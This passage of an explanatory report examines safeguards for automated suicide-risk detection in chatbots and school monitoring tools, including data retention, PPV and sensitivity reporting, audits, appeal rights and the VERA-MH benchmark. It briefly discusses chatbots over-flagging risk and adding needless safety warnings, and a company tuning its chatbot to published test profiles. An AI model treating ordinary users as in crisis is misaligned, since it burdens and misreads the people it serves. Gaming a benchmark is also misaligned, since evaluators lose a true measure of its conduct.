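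Grading doesn't help people the software misses. It also depends on reviewers agreeing about severity, but two trainee psychologists who rated the same chatbot messages agreed on severity only 63 percent of the time. People who never state a plan will be graded near the low end even if they are in great danger.

### Limits on data

Leaks, resale and old records can hurt people whether or not the flag was correct. Running the classifier on the writer's own phone or laptop can reduce this harm, because text leaves the device only if the software flags it. In the worked example, almost 99 percent of users would never send any text to be scanned elsewhere.

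Smaller models may be good enough. The local model in *aipsy-judge* detected 92 percent of crises and, like larger models, tended to over-flag. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, three large models agreed on whether there was a crisis in 93 percent of 3,000 items, though GPT-5 flagged 10.7 percent of items and Claude 16.2 percent. "Local" can mean a clinic's own computer as well as a phone, so the local model's result doesn't prove that a good enough model could run on a student's laptop.

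On-device scanning suits school documents better than chatbots, because a company like OpenAI has to process the conversation on its servers anyway. On-device scanning also would not have prevented the leak in Vancouver, Washington, because that leak exposed only flagged documents.

Short retention might have prevented much of the exposure. If the district or Gaggle had deleted each screenshot once a counselor had dealt with it, reporters would have found few of the 3,500 documents. A school may still need a note that a counselor spoke to the student, but the note doesn't have to contain the student's words.

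A ban on secondary use would stop operators from selling the data or using it for anything but the person's safety. Crisis Text Line's promise never to commercialize its data shows that a promise alone is weak protection, so the ban needs to be in a contract or a law. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbot users currently disclose intimate information without clear rules on how long companies keep it, who analyzes it or whether it trains future models.

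Training software on cleared posts, as Facebook did, is a secondary use that helps the people who are flagged by reducing false flags. A complete ban on secondary use would make this training much harder. Operators could instead ask permission. A student who has just explained that she was joking about an exam might gladly let the company use what she wrote if it meant fewer such conversations.

### Published results, audits and appeals

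Operators could publish how many flags their systems raise, what share reviewers uphold, how they respond, and what parents, counselors or police then find. These figures would show when most of a system's flags are wrong and let schools compare vendors before buying.

PPV alone would be a bad basis for comparing crisis filters. Nelson and colleagues ran the same 1,800 simulated messages through Verily's crisis filter and a general-purpose moderation model from OpenAI. Of the 900 harmless messages, Verily's filter wrongly flagged seven and the OpenAI model only one. Of the 900 crises, Verily's filter missed nine and the OpenAI model missed 523. If 2 percent of messages were crises, the OpenAI model's PPV would be about 90 percent, compared with 72 percent for Verily's filter, so ranking by PPV would favor the system that missed more than half of the crises. The OpenAI model was not built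 for this task, and the comparison comes from Verily, but neither caveat removes the problem with ranking by PPV.

Operators should also publish sensitivity, which is harder to measure because somebody has to read conversations that the software did not flag. At a base rate of 0.15 percent, an auditor would have to read about 67,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 real cases.

The Ash audit shows a cheaper method and its limits. Stamatis and colleagues checked 318 conversations just below the threshold, which their language model had flagged in only one or two of four readings, and found none in which someone at risk had gone without crisis resources. When a check finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about 0.9 percent. The same rule gives 0.5 percent for the 600 random conversations they checked. But only 1 percent of those 600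 involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5 percent would mean that Ash had failed half of the people who needed help. The audit makes that unlikely, but six at-risk conversations are too few to rule out a much lower failure rate among people at risk.

Audits by group would reveal the unequal errors across dialects, languages and races described earlier. They need more data than the other safeguards because the auditor has to find enough real cases within each group. An audit should also report results for people with no recorded group, since the suicide-prediction models that Kaiser Permanente studied did poorly on them.

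People who are flagged need notice, appeal and deletion rights, which help them more directly than statistics do. Notice means telling them that the software flagged them, who saw their words and what happened next. An appeal would let them correct the record, and deletion would remove it. For example, a student whose short story triggered a suicide alert could attach an explanation or have the alert erased. There is little evidence on how many people would use these rights, but they address the lasting record, and successful appeals would give the operator examples of its mistakes.

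Independent validation would help with all of this, because developers now mostly test their own systems. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that less than 0.7 percent of the questions in the health AI benchmarks it examined concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and most of those came from forum posts. Only 9 of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts were in benchmarks built around conversations, which is how people in crisis use chatbots. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop, held at OpenAI's offices with several AI companies present, broadly agreed that companies grading themselves by their own rules is not enough.

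### What VERA-MH tests

The most developed attempt at a shared test is VERA-MH, which the American mental-health company Spring Health has made freely available. In the current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user, following one of 100 invented profiles. Thirty profiles have a high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low and ten none. The recommended test runs two conversations per profile, each up to 30 turns long, and costs about $220 per chatbot.

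A second model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. On each of these five points, the chatbot's conduct counts as best practice, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", or "high potential for harm".

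The judge is about as reliable as a clinician. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version that used ten profiles. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians still disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often because one saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. All six worked for Spring Health, so they may have been more alike than clinicians in general, and none of the profiles was under 18.

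The results suggest that the chatbots usually noticed risk but often failed to ask about it. Clinicians faulted a chatbot for failing to flag risk in only 4 of their 270 ratings on noticing it. In 144 of their 270 ratings on asking about risk, they saw a high potential for harm because the chatbot never checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. A direct question would help both the person in danger and the student who was only complaining about an exam. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may do better.

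VERA-MH penalizes over-reaction only lightly. Under the rules that Bentley and colleagues tested, a chatbot is rated "suboptimal" if it detects risk where there is none or keeps asking unnecessary safety questions, but "high potential for harm" if it misses a real sign of risk. Only 20 of the 200 conversations in the recommended test use a profile with no risk, so treating everyone as suicidal would lower a chatbot's score only slightly. The effect might be even smaller in the current version, because the judge marks a conversation without risk as "not relevant" and moves on. If it does so before checking for a needless warning, the warning isn't scored.

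A benchmark that heavily penalizes missed emergencies could push developers toward chatbots that overstate the urgency of other cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots that missed fewer emergencies were more likely to make this second error. Two easy improvements would be to add more profiles without risk, including jokes, grief and fiction, and to report the two errors separately.

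The test also covers only the chatbot's words, not pop-ups or human escalation outside the conversation, so it can't evaluate a helpline banner, a reviewer or a Trusted Contact alert. Even a good score wouldn't show who gets called after a flag. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune its chatbot to the published profiles or report only its best results. An independent body would have to run the test to prevent this.

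### Where the safeguards conflict

Once flagged text is deleted, nobody can check the flag, including an auditor, a student who wants to appeal or a family that wants to sue. Keeping a sample would partly solve this. A random 400 of the 11,335 flags in the worked example would be enough to estimate the PPV to within about three percentage points, so the operator could delete the other 96 percent once any appeals were over. Measuring misses is harder because it means keeping and reading tens of thousands of conversations that nobody flagged. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations for researchers. This would keep them out of any single company's hands, but it would also create another database that could leak.

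On-device scanning makes auditing harder, since unflagged text never reaches anyone who could check it. Users could volunteer their conversations, but they may not be the people the software misses. Audits by group require a record of people's race, language or sexuality, which a privacy-minded operator would rather not collect. Surveying consenting users would be safer than labeling everyone.

Making Trusted Contact compulsory would reach more people in danger, but it would remove the consent that gives users a reason to trust it. Asking every user once whether they want it, and accepting a refusal, would get much of the benefit.

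Warning users before alerting someone else conflicts with the need for urgent action. ChatGPT warns the user before a reviewer has looked at the case, and the review may take an hour or more. Most people can use that time to call a friend or calm down, but someone who plans to harm themselves that night could turn off the phone or act sooner. No study appears to show how often either happens. A reasonable compromise would be to warn first in most cases, but send the warning and the alert together when the person has described an immediate plan. If a teenager writes that her father hits her, the company should contact her before anyone at home and give her a say in which adult it calls.
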